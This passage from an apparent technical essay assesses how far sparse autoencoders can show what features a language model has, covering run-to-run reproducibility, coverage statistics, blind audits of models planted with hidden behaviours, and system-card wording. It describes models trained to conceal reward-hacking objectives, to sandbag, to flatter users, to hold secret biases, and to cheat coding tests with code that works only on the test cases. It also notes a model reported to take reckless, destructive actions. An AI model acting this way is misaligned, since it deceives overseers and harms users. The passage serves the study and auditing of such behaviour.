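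Even a flawless benchmark of this kind would not settle whether an account is complete, because Chanin's "perfect" dictionary has latents for only a quarter of the planted features.

### Would another training run find the same latents?

If a dictionary were a complete list of a model's features, training it again from different random weights should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one, as in the MCC. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

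Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 for predicting when it would be active, compared with an average of 0.72. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. So a single training run misses latents people would consider worth having. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not an "exhaustive and universal list" of features.

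The overlap depends a lot on the design. It was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, and earlier studies found that over 90% of latents recurred in smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which counts against trying to reach completeness by adding latents.

Latents that have no match in another SAE don't necessarily mean missing information. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it, because many reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none.

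The unstable latents differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. We would expect this if each run chose different axes for the same plane, like the rotated latents in the theoretical examples. Ablating unstable latents also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than ablating stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. But these results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters only in a rare situation would hardly affect them.

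Reproducibility and good scores can also come apart. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one ReLU design on Gemma 2 2B, the loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million. By that measure, the extra data made almost no difference. The latents themselves matched much less well:

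| SAE | Tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Also at least 0.7 similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Agreement on a partner means little without the similarity threshold. For example, a latent for medical words such as "cancer" had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code. Even the stricter percentages may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random weights, which would make matches more likely.

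Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% of latents recurred when the researchers trained on different kinds of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

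According to one theorem, if activations are sparse sums of fixed feature directions and researchers choose the sparsity well, a dictionary that is too small should recover true features, starting with the most prevalent. Larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. The theorem assumes that each feature sometimes occurs without the others, with an adjustment for feature hierarchies.

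Their results are easier to reconcile with those of Paulo and Belrose than they may seem, because latents in a small dictionary mostly represent common features, and many of the latents that don't recur in large ones are rarely active. A latent that persists across seeds and sizes is therefore good evidence of a feature. But if the theory is right, any dictionary with fewer latents than the model has features leaves out the rarest features, however stable its latents are.

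One could try to estimate the number of undiscovered features from the overlap between runs, in the way that ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch. If two dictionaries of 32,768 latents share 42%, and every feature is equally likely to get a latent, the total is

$$\frac{32{,}768}{0.42} \approx 78{,}000$$

The assumption is false, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that some latents recur almost always and others almost never. These unequal chances make the estimate too low, but if many unshared latents aren't features, it is too high. The estimate also omits any feature that no SAE of this type can represent.

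### The statistics of absence

A researcher who has a list of concepts can estimate coverage directly by drawing a random sample and checking how many have a latent. Suppose that 60 of 100 do. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

so the true coverage is likely to be within about 10 percentage points of 60%. The Wilson interval, which corrects this calculation slightly, runs from 50% to 69% at the 95% confidence level.

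If every concept in the sample has a latent, the researcher can calculate an upper limit on the share of the full list that lacks one. If that share is $m$, the chance that a random sample of 300 concepts includes none without a latent is $(1-m)^{300}$. This is about 5% when $m$ is 1%, so the researcher can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the list lacks a latent. In general, the limit is about $3/n$ for a sample of $n$ concepts, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would require a sample of 30,000.

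These figures assume that the person checking never accepts a false match, which is optimistic when a dictionary has thousands of latents to choose from. If $c$ is the true coverage and $a$ is the share of missing concepts that the checker wrongly matches to some latent, the observed coverage is

$$c + a(1-c)$$

Suppose the matching rule finds a false match for a fraction $a$ of the concepts an SAE is missing. If $a = 0.2$, an observed coverage of 60% means a true coverage of 50%. If $a = 0.5$, finding no gaps among 300 concepts shows only that less than 2% are missing, at 95% confidence. Researchers could estimate $a$ by applying the same rule to an SAE with parts frozen at random values, though its latents may produce false matches at a different rate from those of a fully trained SAE.

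How researchers draw the sample can matter even more. Suppose that a model represents a million concepts, that the $n$th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/n$, and that a dictionary has latents for the 10,000 most common. If researchers pick concepts at random from the million, they will find 1% coverage. If they pick random passages and check the concepts in them, they will find about 68%, because common concepts come up more often. Both numbers are correct, but the second measures coverage of ordinary text, which isn't much help to someone worried about a rare and dangerous concept.

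A sample also supports conclusions only about the population it came from. Templeton and colleagues' result for the London boroughs is evidence about coverage of boroughs, and perhaps of similar place names, but it would be a poor estimate of coverage for emotions or legal concepts.

A sample drawn from the list can't include features that nobody has thought of, such as the "flipped" feature in Othello-GPT before researchers thought of it. A larger sample doesn't help, because the calculation puts no limit on what lies outside the list. Researchers can only look for such features indirectly, for example by testing the part of the activation that the readout leaves out.

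### Blind audits

Another indirect approach is to plant something in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. This tests the whole investigation, including the choice of prompts and the interpretation of results.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found it. In a separate 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

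Four attempts is a small sample. With three successes, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 95%, using the same method as for coverage. The result also applies to only one model with one objective, and auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent could chat with a model and use one other tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It made 16 attempts per model with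 each tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many different openings for the target to continue outside the normal chat format. SAEs helped little with any type of target.

An SAE did help in one case. One of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents was biased against regulating AI. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about policy. But an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, led to 14 successes out of 16, and two tools that used only prompts led to 15.

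One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming was active, but the agent didn't use this clue and went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. A failed audit therefore doesn't show that the dictionary lacked the relevant latent. The agent saw only latents from one layer, on 50 generic prompts, after a filter had removed latents that seemed incoherent. The latents for a behaviour that appears only in discussions of a particular law might never have activated on those prompts.

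Audits with known answers are valuable because they show how much weight to give to a search that finds nothing. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden behaviour, and let $d$ be the chance that the audit would find it. If there are no false alarms, the probability after an unsuccessful audit is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and a method that finds 58% of such behaviours finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. The average success rate on the hardest group of AuditBench models was 22%, and at that rate the chance would fall only to about 8%. Both figures hold only if a real hidden behaviour is as easy to find as a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that it may be harder, because narrow training of the kind they used leaves unusually clear traces.

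### How a developer words its conclusions

In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic writes that it "experimented with" SAE features and other interpretability methods "as practical tools for investigating model behavior". Anthropic makes no claim about completeness here, and the evidence supports using SAEs this way.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains a stronger claim about presence. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". A latent or probe that responds during such actions would be a good start, but it might respond to any text about breaking rules, such as a news story, just as a probe for politicians can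 turn out to detect politics in general. To support the word "aware", researchers would have to show that the latent or probe distinguishes the model's own transgressions from descriptions of someone else's.

Claims about absence are harder to support. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals". This claim is about the whole model, and both behavioural tests and interpretability could support it. The lack of an SAE latent for dangerous goals would add very little support. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods used on that model, Anthropic trained the SAE on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from partway through its later training. Its latents included ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".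 Finding these is informative, but a motive for which no latent was found could still be in another layer, have appeared after the snapshot, or be too rare to have a latent.

None of these three statements depends on inferring that something is absent because no latent for it was active. But conclusions can be overconfident for other reasons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, partly because the evaluating models mostly come from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Similarly, two SAEs with the same architecture can agree because they miss the same things.

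### A graded standard

How much validation a claim needs depends on how much it asserts. The evidence in the preceding sections suggests the following minimum for four common claims:

| Claim | Checks it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This feature is present | Accurate detection on new kinds of data, a clear margin over control tasks and random baselines and, for a latent, recurrence across seeds | Whether the model uses it |
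| This feature is used | An edit that changes the feature, spares other properties and affects the output more than random edits of the same size | Whether other features do the same job |
| Coverage of this set is at least $x$ | A random sample from a list made without the dictionary, a fixed matching rule, an estimate of false matches and a lower confidence limit of at least $x$ | Everything outside the list |
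| Nothing relevant to this behaviour is missing | Behaviour that survives on the described part of the readout alone, no useful information in the leftover, and successful blind audits of similar planted behaviours | Inputs unlike those tested |

For the first claim, researchers should also choose the latent on one set of examples and test it on another. With 16,000 candidates, the best latent will look good on the first set partly by luck. Even after these checks, a probe may be combining several features into one score, as with "red triangle", so it is safer to say only that the information is present.

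A claim about coverage has to use the lower bound of the confidence interval. For example, finding 60 of 100 concepts supports a claim of at least 50% coverage, before any correction for false matches. Researchers should also use linear probes to check that the concepts are decodable at the layer they are examining.

The last claim matters most for safety, and researchers can test it without a full list of features. Suppose someone claims to have found everything a model uses to decide whether to refuse a harmful request. They could take 3,000 requests, keep only the latents they can describe, and replace the rest of each activation with the corresponding part from another request. If none of the 3,000 decisions changed, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of changes is below about 0.1%. They would then test the rest of the activation by itself, in case it contained a second copy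 of the same information.

A failure could be a false alarm caused by an unnatural activation, and a pass would apply only to requests like those in the sample. If one request in a million contained a trigger phrase that made the model comply, there would be a 99.7% chance that none of the 3,000 sampled requests contained it. Researchers could estimate $d$ for this kind of omission by planting such triggers in copies of the model and measuring how often their method found them. They could then defend the claim that, on requests like those in the sample, whatever the readout leaves out changes fewer than 1 decision in 1,000.
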